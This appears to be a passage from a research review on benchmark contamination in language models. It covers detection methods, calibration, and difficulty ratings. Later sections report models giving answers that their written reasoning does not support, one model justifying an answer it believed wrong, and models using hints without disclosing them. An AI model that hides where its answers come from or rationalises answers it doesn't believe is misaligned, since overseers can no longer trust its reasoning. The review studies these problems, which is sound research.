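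Zhang and colleagues applied PaCoST to ten public models and six popular benchmarks, and 24 of the 60 combinations came out as contaminated, including at least one for nine of the ten models and for every benchmark. With 60 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about three false alarms. Dividing the threshold by 60 to allow for this leaves seven positive results, in five models. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, but rewording still could. In WinoGrande, for example, the model must decide which of two things a sentence refers to, and the answer can depend on a single word. A control model whose training data predated the benchmarks would have shown how much of the gap comes from rewording alone.

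*MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial control for the effect of rewording. It contains 5,900 new questions about recent images, modelled on an older test for models that process pictures. PaCoST gave a weaker signal on the new questions than on the old ones. If rewording alone caused the signal, it should have been similar on both sets. However, AI models wrote the new questions, so another model's rewording may change their style less than it changes the style of the old ones.

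PaCoST can also miss contamination if the model recognises a reworded item. Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler version in which they asked the model about the correct answer instead of its own, but this version failed to detect the contaminated Llama. They suggest the model could identify the correct answer under both wordings.

### LogProber: a familiar question or a certain answer

A model can be certain of an answer because the question is easy for it. In *LogProber*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) give the example of the digits 178 repeated several times, with the last 8 missing. Many models will supply the 8 with a probability close to 1, although they have almost certainly never seen that question. Certainty about the answer is therefore a poor sign that a model has seen the question before. Yax and colleagues examine the question instead, because a model can seldom work out its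 exact wording.

LogProber keeps a running total of the log-probabilities of a question's tokens. If the text is familiar, the model soon gives each new token a probability near 1 and the total levels off, whereas the total for an unfamiliar text keeps changing. The method sorts the values and measures the area under the curve. Yax and colleagues call the logarithm of this area the Safe Score, and a score below 1 suggests that the model has seen the question.

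Yax and colleagues tested this on the Cognitive Reflection Test, seven short puzzles that psychologists have used for years. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, the bat costs £1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The 7-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model had an average Safe Score of −0.40 on the original puzzles and 2.64 on new ones with the same structure, written after the model was trained. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the new puzzles in three ways, showing it each puzzle 30 times.

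| What the model learned to predict | Does the question look familiar? | Does accuracy rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Yes | Yes |
| Answer, given the question | No | Yes |
| Question alone | Yes | No |

A model can thus be familiar with a question without knowing its answer, and vice versa. LogProber would miss a leak through ordinary fine-tuning, which usually trains a model only on the answers. And if it finds that a question is familiar, the model may still be confident in its answer because it can solve the problem.

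To compare LogProber with CDD, which looks for low variety across repeated answers, the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on 100 MMLU questions, with 100 copies of each. LogProber was right about whether the model had seen a question 98% of the time. CDD flagged seen and unseen questions alike and was right 50% of the time. It even flagged the questions in a version of the model that had trained on none of them, probably because a strong model gives the same letter every time.

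That success depended on strong exposure. When the learning rate was ten times lower, so each copy changed the model less, LogProber found only 13% of the seen MMLU questions and 1% of the seen questions in BigCodeBench, a programming test. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026), other signs of memorisation also barely separated lightly exposed items from unseen ones, but they separated heavily exposed items almost perfectly.

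### CoDeC: the effect of adding an example

CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, measures how well a model predicts the whole text of an item, and whether an example from the same dataset helps. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, place one such example *e* before an item *x* and compute the change in average log-probability per token:

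Δ(*x*) = log *p*(*x* | *e*) − log *p*(*x*).

The score for a dataset of *N* items is the share for which the example makes the text less predictable:

*S* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **1**[Δ(*x*ᵢ) < 0].

When a model has not trained on a dataset, a preceding example from it makes the next item easier to predict by showing the usual style and format. A model that has trained on the dataset gains little from the example, which may also interfere with its recall. For instance, placing another GSM8K problem before the robe question might raise the question's average log-probability from −2.1 to −1.8 for an unexposed model, but lower it from −0.4 to −0.5 for an exposed one.

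Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with public training data, using recent texts as the unseen datasets. CoDeC distinguished seen datasets from unseen ones with an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. The researchers treat CoDeC scores above 80% as a strong sign of contamination and scores below 60% as generally no evidence of it.

The most convincing case is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose full training data is private. It scored 100% on GSM8K's training questions and 27% on its test questions. This fits the developers' account that they trained on the training questions and removed material that overlapped heavily with the test questions.

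CoDeC measures how familiar a model is with a kind of text, and a model can be familiar with it without having seen a particular item. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, its CoDeC score was also high for MMLU questions outside the training set. The method also failed on GPT-OSS 20B, which scored above 99% on every dataset because it kept trying to end the text and start a chat or a chain of thought.

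*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) reports CoDeC scores on MATH of 45.9% for Qwen3-4B and 14.9% for Pythia-1.4B, whose training data is older than the benchmark. It concludes that Qwen3-4B could solve much of the test by recall, which reads too much into the scores. The difference between the models is suspicious, but 45.9% is well inside the range that Zawalski and colleagues consider unremarkable, and a CoDeC score doesn't measure how many answers a model can recall.

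Senatorov and colleagues also built a version of GSM8K that keeps the word problems but gives new meanings to plus, minus, times and divide. All five models they tested scored 0% on it. The models can't have become less familiar with the word problems, since those didn't change. The more likely cause is that each item now included definitions of the operators, so an example made the format of the next item easier to predict. Zawalski and colleagues warn that format changes, such as added labels, can lower the score even for training data.

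### Hard tests, easy tests and exposure

Any comparison of confidence on seen and unseen items also has to account for how difficult the items are. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on six sets of questions. The models were 88% confident on average but right 79% of the time, and this gap differed greatly between hard and easy questions.

The clearest results come from LifeEval, a test that varies the difficulty while keeping the task the same. Given a person's sex and current age, a model guesses the age at which they will die and states how likely the guess is to be within a given number of years. Official life tables supply the true probability. As the task became easier, the models' confidence rose, but less than the true probability did. When the guess had to be within one year, their average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability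 was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

The same test can be hard for one model and easy for another. On logic questions from the American law school entrance exam, Llama-3.1-70B was right 38% of the time and 90% confident, while OpenAI's o3 was right 97% of the time and 82% confident. If the answers leaked and Llama's accuracy rose to 97% while its confidence stayed at 90%, Llama would look slightly underconfident, as models usually do on an easy test, even though the questions would be just as hard for anyone who had not seen them.

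A researcher who compares an old public test with a harder new one may therefore find overconfidence only on the new test, even if exposure has not affected confidence. Models also don't always state high confidence on a test they have seen. Michael and colleagues think the answers to SciQ, a set of science questions, were probably in the models' training data, yet o3 answered 98% of the questions correctly and was only 83% confident.

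The life tables behind LifeEval are also public, so the researchers had another model check the written reasoning for signs of them. It found clear use of specific values in 22% of the responses. The pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones remained among the 51% of responses that showed no sign of the tables, although a model may use a table without mentioning it. Two of the models that used the tables most, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the best calibrated on LifeEval. Unlike an answer key, life tables contain the probabilities themselves, so remembering them can help a model state the right confidence.

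### Calibration on seen items and matched variants

We can test whether good calibration would carry over to new questions by giving the same model matched variants of the items it has seen. The figures in this table are invented.

| Model | Questions | Right | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 100 seen items | 90% | 90% |
| Exposed | 100 matched variants | 60% | 85% |
| Unexposed, case A | The original 100 items | 60% | 85% |
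| Unexposed, case B | The original 100 items | 60% | 65% |

The exposed model looks perfectly calibrated on the seen items but is overconfident by 25 points on the variants, about five times the standard error for 100 questions. A user who relied on the seen-item result would trust the model far too much on new problems.

The variants alone can't show what exposure did to the model's confidence. The exposed model's results are identical in cases A and B, so we need the unexposed model to tell them apart. In case A, the unexposed model is already overconfident. Exposure raised accuracy by 30 points and confidence by only 5, which hid that overconfidence. In case B, the unexposed model is fairly well calibrated. Exposure raised its confidence by 25 points on the original items, and confidence also rose on the variants, where accuracy did not improve.

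ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, provide results for questions that models are unlikely to have seen. They collected the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could know the answer to. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several had worse Brier scores than a baseline that guesses at random and states its confidence accordingly. The benchmark has no matching set of seen questions, so it can't show whether the same models would look better calibrated on a test they had trained on.

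### The missing experiment

The direct way to answer this question is to train a model on test items, then compare its stated confidence with that of an unexposed version. Such experiments are very hard to find. Studies that control exposure usually record accuracy or token probabilities, while studies of stated confidence usually use existing models without controlling whether they saw the test items in training.

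The closest evidence concerns models that have memorised their fine-tuning data. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compares such a model with a normally trained one using expected calibration error. This measure sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group *m* by its share of the *N* predictions:

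ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ/*N*) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

The error was 0.204 for the over-memorised model and 0.145 for the normal one. Most of the over-memorised model's predictions had confidence above 0.9. This supports the idea that memorisation leads to overconfidence, but the study measured the probability the model assigned to its predictions and did not ask it to state its confidence as a percentage.

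Fine-tuning can also change confidence when no test items have leaked. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well confidence separated good outputs from bad ones across 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure. Fine-tuning made the separation worse in 112 cases and better in 104. Measures based on token probability tended to become overconfident, while measures based on agreement between repeated answers tended to become underconfident. Confidence also depended on how closely an output resembled the training data, regardless of the output's quality. An experiment on exposure therefore needs to compare the exposed model with an unexposed one that has had the same amount and style of fine-tuning, because the original model would differ from the exposed one in more than its knowledge of the test.

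Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment already has much of the design needed to test this. They trained a model on 8,000 benchmark questions four times each, 5,000 12 times, 2,000 36 times and another 2,000 144 times, and held out 10,000. Asking the model for its percentage confidence in each answer would show whether stated confidence rises with the number of copies, and whether it rises as fast as accuracy. Researchers would first need to compare the groups using a model that hadn't been trained on the questions, because Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that some groups differ in ways unrelated to contamination.

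The questions could follow the format of *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), which measures confidence in each of four options in turn, using both P(True) and a stated percentage. Asking about every option would also show whether exposure lowers confidence in the wrong options or raises confidence in all four. Bordt and Pawelczyk's small model might not give meaningful percentages, so the experiment would probably need a larger model trained to follow instructions.

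## Does having seen an item change how hard the model says it is?

A model can be certain that the answer to the robe question is 3 bolts and still expect many ten-year-olds to get it wrong. Its difficulty rating is therefore separate from its confidence, and having seen the question could change one without changing the other. There is good evidence that models underestimate how hard questions are for students. We don't know whether exposure contributes to this, because nobody seems to have compared difficulty ratings from versions of the same model that had and hadn't seen the questions.

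### Three questions about difficulty

Researchers ask models three different questions about difficulty. The first is whether the model can solve an item, which we can check by having it try. The second is how hard the item is for the model, which we can check against how often it fails in repeated attempts. The third is how hard the item is for a student, which we can check only against results from real students.

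Exposure changes the correct answer to some of these questions about difficulty but not others. If training on the robe question raises a model's success rate from 60% to 98%, the question has become easier for the model, and the model is right to rate it as easier for itself. The share of ten-year-olds who get it wrong has not changed, so exposure gives the model no reason to change its rating of how hard the question is for pupils. Answer-blind reasoning requires both ratings to match those of the unexposed model, which would make the exposed model's rating of the difficulty for itself inaccurate.

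### Tasks that models wrote and then rejected

Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, argue that memorisation makes models overstate their ability to solve problems. They asked four models to write tasks in science, technology, engineering and medicine that were difficult but "just the right side of your feasibility boundary". In a separate step, the model had to confirm that it could do each task. Each model contributed 34 tasks per field.

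The researchers then made three altered versions of every task, each in the same three steps. First, Gemini 1.5 Flash replaced technical terms with related ones and adjusted the data to fit. Google Translate then put the instructions, but not the data, into German, Spanish or French. Finally, a program changed the numbers in the data by about 15% and reordered any lists whose order didn't matter. The robe question, for example, might become German instructions about a cloak, with English data giving 2.3 rolls of blue cloth. The model that had written the original either solved the altered task or declared it infeasible.

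Let *F*(*τ*) be 1 if the model calls a task *τ* feasible and 0 if it doesn't. For *m* original tasks *τ*ᵢ, each with *n* altered versions *P*ⱼ(*τ*ᵢ), the score is

MIRAGE = (1/*m*) Σᵢ (1/*n*) Σⱼ **1**[*F*(*P*ⱼ(*τ*ᵢ)) = 0].

This is the share of altered tasks that the model labels infeasible. It would be 0 if the model never changed its first verdict.

| Model | Science | Technology | Engineering | Medicine | All |
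|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large 24.11 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models accepted the originals because they remembered similar problems and solutions, particularly in science and medicine, where textbook problems follow standard forms. The pattern is weak for medicine because that was Mistral's lowest-scoring field.

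The scores show that the models' verdicts were unstable, but not that memorisation was the cause. Kale and Nadadur did not check whether any of the original tasks were in a model's training data. The models composed the tasks themselves, so many may have been new.

The alterations may also have made some tasks impossible, in which case the model was right to call them infeasible. Raising every number by 15% makes probabilities that added up to 1 add up to 1.15. New technical terms may make no sense together, and German instructions may not match the labels in English data. The researchers spot-checked 10% of the samples while refining the process, but they don't report how many of the altered tasks a competent person could still solve.

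The prompts differed too. To confirm an original, the researchers described it as "a simple task" and asked for a one-word verdict. For the altered versions, they also asked for a brief solution or an explanation. A model might have rejected some of its unaltered tasks under the second prompt, especially since it had written them to be at the limit of its ability. Asking about the originals again with the second prompt would have shown how often this happens.

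A second measure, SKEW, counts disagreements within each set of four tasks, made up of the original and its three altered versions. With *t* tasks in each set *S*ᵢ,

SKEW = (1/*m*) Σᵢ (number of pairs in *S*ᵢ with different verdicts) / (*t*(*t* − 1)/2).

Four tasks make six pairs. If the model rejects all three altered versions, each disagrees with the original, so SKEW is 3/6, or 0.5. If it rejects only two, SKEW rises to 4/6. The reported totals run from 0.32 for Claude to 0.51 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but some of the reported figures can't be right. Claude's total is lower than its score in any of the four fields. Mistral's science score is 0.34, but a model that rejects 96% of the altered versions must have a SKEW of at least 0.48.

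### Ratings compared with students' results

Researchers have much better data on the third question, because exam boards record how many students get each item right. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared students' results with 21 models' ratings of the difficulty of about 4,200 questions. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), a Cambridge English reading test, and the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a model's ratings and the students' results put the questions in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

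The average correlation was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for the medical exam to 0.41 for SAT mathematics. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44, higher than the newer GPT-5 at 0.34. The advanced models bunched their ratings towards the easy end of the scale, and the models tended to agree with one another more than with the students.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the curse of knowledge, the difficulty people have in imagining not knowing something they know. Among the hardest third of questions for students, the share that over 90% of the models answered correctly was 70.4% for the medical exam, 32.2% for SAT mathematics, and between 22% and 26% for the two reading tests. When many medical students get a question wrong but almost every model gets it right, a model's own success on it is a poor guide to how hard students find it.

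We can't tell from this whether the models had seen the questions. A medical question could seem easy because the model has memorized it or because the model has learned a lot of medicine.

In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in newer models. They sorted 1,443 SAT reading and writing questions into easy, medium and hard. GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions too low, and all the models struggled to identify the hard ones. The best language model, GPT-4.1, did slightly worse than ConvBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on examples with known difficulty. This is not fully independent evidence, because the two studies share several researchers and probably most of their SAT reading questions.

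### When the model can see the answer

Li and colleagues gave the models the correct answer along with each question to be rated. A model that would have had trouble with "half that much" may no longer notice the difficulty once it has read that the answer is 3. In that respect, showing a model the answer may resemble its having seen the question before.

It also weakens one of the study's main conclusions, that models can't predict their own errors. Li and colleagues tested whether a model gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions it later got wrong. The average AUROC was 56%, where 50% is chance, and GPT-5 scored highest, at 67%. But the models had the answers when they rated the questions and not when they tried to solve them. They were also asked how hard each question was in general, not how hard it was for them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would answer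 "how hard is this for you?"

A better test would have the same model rate the same questions with and without the answers. The published studies mostly use one condition or the other, so we can only compare across studies. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) gave ten models 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The prompts contained the question, the options and descriptions of any pictures, but apparently no answers. The models still underestimated difficulty, so the effect does not seem to require a visible answer. The size of the underestimate is uncertain because it depends on how the researchers converted the exam's difficulty scale to the 1–10 scale the models used. The exams date from 2017 to 2022, so the models may have seen the questions in training.

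*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) comes closest to comparing seen and unseen material. It uses USMLE questions made public in 2024 and questions from PANCE, the licensing exam for American physician assistants, whose difficulty data are not public. The models rating difficulty had the answers. Claude Opus 5's ratings correlated with students' results at 0.443 on the USMLE questions and 0.488 on the PANCE questions.

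If the model had relied on remembered difficulty data, we would expect a higher correlation for the public exam. The correlation was slightly lower, but with only 201 and 158 questions in the two test sets, the difference could easily be chance. The exams also differ in their content and candidates, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of exposure. The results show that a recent model can rank medical questions by difficulty much better than the 0.13 average in Li and colleagues' study suggests.

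The form of the question also matters. In Xiong and colleagues' study, the best open model had a correlation of 0.349 on the USMLE questions when it rated them one at a time, and 0.424 when it judged which of two questions was harder and the researchers combined those judgements into a single ranking. GPT-4o's correlation varied from 0.55 on SAT mathematics in Li and colleagues' study to between 0.01 and 0.15 in another study, where researchers asked it what percentage of pupils would solve a mathematics question.

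### Asking a model to act as a weaker student

Another approach is to have the model answer as a student would, then count the mistakes. Li and colleagues told models that they were students with low proficiency in the subject. This usually changed accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, and sometimes raised it. GPT-5's score on SAT mathematics fell from 92.4% to 91.4%, while GPT-4o's score on the medical exam rose from 95.2% to 96.0%.

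Newer models have the same problem. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared simulated pupils with 2,359 Norwegian schoolchildren who took reading tests. The children answered 68.7% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4 answered 97.4% correctly and Gemini-3.7-Flash 98.5%, although the prompt included a warning that the pupil might not always answer correctly. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the children's than any of the models did.

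In a reading test, the passage contains most of what the reader needs, so a model that reads well can get nearly everything right without having seen the questions before. A model's failure to act like a weak student is therefore not evidence that it has memorised the test.

Balog and Bakken got closer to the children's results by limiting the information available to the model. The model first extracts a fixed number of statements from the passage, then answers using only those statements. The limit stands in for a child's working memory, so the model doesn't have to simulate forgetting the rest. This works because the information is in the passage, but hiding the passage will not remove an answer the model has memorised.

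*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models cannot truly "unknow" how to solve a problem, so their expert knowledge still shapes their answers when they play a novice. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore changes what the model knows instead of relying on role-play. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) models learners' behaviour directly. On three sets of real student data, the gap between its simulated scores and the real ones was 2.4 to 8.4 times smaller than with the best alternative.

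Role-play can still be useful for ranking questions by difficulty. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated classes of up to 300 pupils at four levels of ability, using official descriptions of what pupils at each level can do. They compared the results with those of real American pupils on 631 mathematics questions. When they asked ten open models directly what percentage of pupils would solve each question, the correlations with the real results were close to zero. With simulated classes, the best combination of models reached correlations of 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12.

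Models that were worse at mathematics often simulated pupils more accurately. Gemma-2-27B solved 74% of the questions itself, and the results of its simulated grade 12 class had a correlation of 0.78 with the real results. Qwen2.5-32B solved 93% and had a correlation of only 0.51. Being worse at mathematics didn't always help, since Llama-3-8B solved fewer questions than Qwen (81%) but had a correlation of only 0.44. The simulated pupils also made different mistakes from real ones. Their most common wrong answer matched that of real pupils on 31–47% of the questions, depending on the model, compared with 25–33% for a wrong option picked at random.

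The questions are public, so the models may have trained on them. Acquaye and colleagues argue that the models had not memorised the pupils' results, or they would have done better when asked for the percentages directly. This is reasonable, but a model could have memorised the questions and answers without the statistics. Its simulated pupils would then do too well on the questions it remembered, making those questions look easier than they are.

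Greater ability does not always make a model worse at playing a novice. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated pupils in conversation with trainee and practising teachers. Each pupil had a written profile listing what it knew and which mistakes it should make. The paper uses the term "competence leakage" for when a pupil shows knowledge or understanding beyond its profile. For example, a pupil that is supposed to always subtract the smaller digit from the larger might instead borrow from the tens column.

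They took cases in which GPT-5.3-chat had broken its profile and gave the teacher's questions from those cases to several models. On the subtraction task, GPT-5.3-chat broke its profile again in 61.7% of trials when it received the question alone, and in 88.3% when the earlier conversation came first. More capable models generally broke the profile less often, perhaps because they are better at following detailed instructions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.3-chat, since it had already failed all of these cases. Having GPT-5.5 reason for longer didn't consistently help, and it slightly increased leakage when the model had the earlier conversation.

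### Measuring difficulty before and after exposure

None of these studies controlled what the model had seen, so they can't show how exposure affects its difficulty ratings. The nearest controlled experiment is about how much a model can recall. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the diaries of invented people, each with one to eight entries, then asked for all of a person's entries. Small models produced a seemingly random number of entries. Larger models with enough training data tended to produce the right number, even though each entry had been a separate document in training.

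A model's output can thus reflect how much it has learned about a subject, so exposure could plausibly also affect how hard a model says an item is for it. But the models in this experiment only reproduced diary entries and did not judge whether anything was hard, for themselves or for anyone else.

Researchers could measure the effect directly by training exposed and unexposed versions of a model, as Sun and colleagues did. The items would have known student results and be absent from the original training data. Researchers would ask both versions all three questions about each item, without showing the answer. They would also ask about matched variants, to see whether any change extended to similar items.

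Suppose 35% of ten-year-olds get the robe question wrong. The unexposed model might estimate 30% and the exposed model 10%. If the two versions gave similar estimates for the matched variants, the 20-point gap on the robe question would be due to having seen that particular question. Showing the unexposed model the answer would then test whether reading an answer lowers the estimate as much as remembering it does. Exposure might also make no difference, if the model bases its estimate on the question's length and wording rather than on its own attempt to solve it.

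## Does a model's written reasoning show that it already knew the answer?

A mismatch between a model's written solution and its final answer can show that the model had memorized the answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives an example from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high school students. The problem asks for the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has a least common multiple of 2025. Contestants write the probability as a fraction *m*/*n* in lowest terms and give *m* + *n* as their answer.

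Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², it has 5 × 3 = 15 divisors, which form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets. A subset qualifies if at least one member is divisible by 3⁴ and at least one by 5². Twelve of the divisors are not divisible by 3⁴, so 2¹² subsets fail the first condition. Ten are not divisible by 5², so 2¹⁰ subsets fail the second. Eight divisors are divisible by neither, so 2⁸ subsets fail both conditions, and we add these back because we have subtracted them twice:

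32,768 − 4,096 − 1,024 + 256 = 27,904.

The empty set fails both conditions, so this count already excludes it. The probability is 27,904/32,768 = 109/128, so the answer is 109 + 128 = 237.

Claude also reached 27,904, but then subtracted the empty set a second time to get 27,903. It correctly found that 27,903/32,768 is in lowest terms, which would have made its answer 60,671. Instead, it wrote that 27,903 + 32,768 = 237.

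No step in the model's working leads to 237. AIME answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the model may have had a reason to reject 60,671. But a blind guess would be right only about one time in a thousand, and Anthropic concluded that the model had probably memorised the answer. Its staff searched the training data and found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by other models, all of which their filters had missed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92.8% on the 2025 AIME without tools. Anthropic warns that contamination may have inflated this score but doesn't estimate by how much.

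Similar reasoning appeared on about 1% of the science and mathematics questions that Anthropic used in training. Typically, the model settled confidently on one answer in its reasoning and then gave a different one at the end. Anthropic thinks the model had most likely recognised the question. In an extreme case, a partly trained version of the model insisted that the answer to an ambiguous visual puzzle was F but kept writing E, the expected answer in training. After asking what was wrong with itself, the model gave up and wrote a justification for E.

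We notice these cases only because the reasoning contains an error. If Claude had not subtracted the extra 1, it could have written a correct solution and still taken the answer from memory.

Models sometimes mention what they remember. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified includes a task, django-14725, whose tests require a parameter called edit_only that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 noted in its chain of thought that there is such a parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did add the parameter in 4.1, and GPT-5.2 was editing code from before that version's release. The chain of thought shows which outside knowledge shaped the solution, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 had seen the task or its fix, because Django's public release notes also describe the parameter.

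### Hints that models use without mentioning

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced a standard test of how often models mention an answer they have been given. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. It then gets the same question with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours A, an answer key in the question's metadata, or a piece of leaked grading code. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch. Another model then reads the chain of thought and judges whether it mentions the hint and relies on it.

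A 2026 replication ran this test on thirty models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All thirty disclosed the hint less often when it was correct than when it was wrong, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap comes from the method. A correct hint can only change the answer to a question the model got wrong unaided, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second attempt without using the hint. Leaving out every question a model ever solved unaided reduced the median gap to 19 points, but all thirty models still showed a gap.

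The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Most models had only a few dozen usable questions with correct hints on each benchmark, and an older judge model found much less disclosure than a newer one in the same transcripts. Many of the newest models also show only a summary of their reasoning, which could leave out a mention of the hint.

Models probably disclose correct hints less often than wrong ones because they can often build a sound argument for a correct answer without mentioning the hint. To argue for a wrong answer, they have to make a mistake or cite the hint. The published answers to a test are nearly always right, so a memorised answer resembles a correct hint. The comparison is loose because a model can point to a hint in the prompt but may have no record of where a memorised answer came from. Similarly, a model can use a known outcome in a forecast without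 mentioning it.

### Forcing an immediate answer

Another approach is to stop the model from writing any reasoning, as Lan and colleagues do in their Zero-CoT Probe, published in May 2026. They expect a model that has trained on a question to have learned a direct link from the question to its answer, so it should still be able to give the answer without working it out.

With an open model, the researchers write the start of the reply, up to where the final answer goes, and the model has to continue from there. With a commercial model, they can only instruct it to give the answer and nothing else. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 followed this instruction at least 92% of the time.

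A model may still get the right answer by calculating quickly without writing anything down. Lan and colleagues therefore compare each original question with a matched variant. In one original, a stack of 6 books is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, so the average book has 160 pages. In the variant, a stack of 5 notebooks is 15 inches thick, with 90 pages to the inch, so the average notebook has 270 pages. If the model does much better on the originals, they attribute the difference to memorisation. One AI model wrote the variants and two others checked them. Human reviewers then examined 100 variants of GSM8K questions and 100 of MATH questions. They found one error in each set and judged over 90% to be as difficult as the original.

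The probe uses four measures. Accuracy is the share of immediate answers that are correct. Consistency is the share that match the answer the same model gives after reasoning in full, which researchers can calculate without an answer key. The other two require the model's probabilities. One is the probability of the first token of the correct answer, and the other is an average over all *K* of its tokens. For a question *x* and answer tokens *t*₁ to *t*_K, this average is

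*P*_all = exp((1/*K*) Σₖ log *P*(*t*ₖ | *x*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ₋₁)).

If the answer 160 consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, *P*_all is the cube root of their product, or about 0.71.

For each measure, a one-sided test gives a *p*-value for the gap between the originals and the variants. Lan and colleagues convert *p* into a score that they call Contamination Confidence:

*B* = 1/(−*e* · *p* · ln *p*) if *p* is at most 1/*e*, and 1 otherwise,

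*C* = *B*/(*B* + 1).

*B* is an upper limit on how strongly the data favour contamination over no contamination. The score *C* is calculated as if the two were equally likely beforehand, so it starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1. When *p* is 0.05, *B* is about 2.5 and *C* is 0.71, so the probability of contamination under that assumption is at most 71% and could be much lower.

The score depends on the number of questions tested, so it doesn't measure how badly contamination has affected a model, although Lan and colleagues present it partly in that way. In one of their experiments, accuracy was about 10 points higher on the originals with 50, 100 and 1,000 questions. The score still rose from 0.58 to 0.79 to 1.00, because a gap of that size is less likely to arise by chance in a larger sample.

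The researchers first tested the probe on two 7-billion-parameter mathematics models that, according to their developers, were trained on the GSM8K and MATH training questions. As a control, they used GSM1K, a set of similar arithmetic questions published after both models. The table gives the share of immediate answers that were correct.

| Model | Questions | Original | Reworded | Matched variants |
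|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH (seen) | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH (seen) | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K (seen) | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM1K (unseen) | 23.3% | not tested | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM1K (unseen) | 16.0% | not tested | 18.3% |

Rewording questions defeats most older contamination detectors, but much of Qwen2.5-Math's advantage on questions it had seen before survived rewording. When it had to answer immediately, the model got 42.3% of reworded GSM8K questions right, compared with 33.2% of the variants. The advantage disappeared when it could write out its reasoning, with scores of 94.6% and 96.2%. A reader who saw only the full solutions would have had no sign that the model had seen one set before.

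Two questions can seem equally hard and still differ in how easily a model can answer them immediately, so a gap between them doesn't always mean memorisation. The full-reasoning scores can't rule this out, because they are too close to 100% to show a difference in difficulty. The GSM1K results are more reassuring, since the researchers made those variants in the same way and found no clear gap. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math on reworded versions of half of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The probe showed a large gap on that half and no significant gap on the other.

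Lan and colleagues then applied the probe to the public test questions of GSM8K and MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, without knowing whether the models had seen them. Qwen2.5-Math showed signs of contamination on both tests. Qwen-3 showed them only on MATH-500, where the average first-token probability was 0.34 for the originals and 0.25 for the variants. GPT-4o correctly answered 55.7% of the original GSM8K questions and 53.0% of the variants, for a score of 0.86. On MATH-500, it correctly answered 38.0% of the originals and 32.9% of the variants, for a score of 0.98. GPT-5.1's score was 0.55 on both tests, which is close to no evidence of contamination.

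GPT-5.1 could still be contaminated despite its result, and Lan and colleagues don't claim otherwise. For commercial models, researchers can use only the two measures based on the text of the answer, and these are less sensitive. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math scored just 0.52 on the accuracy measure but above 0.99 on the measures based on probabilities, so a commercial model with the same exposure would have passed.

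### Reading the answer inside the model

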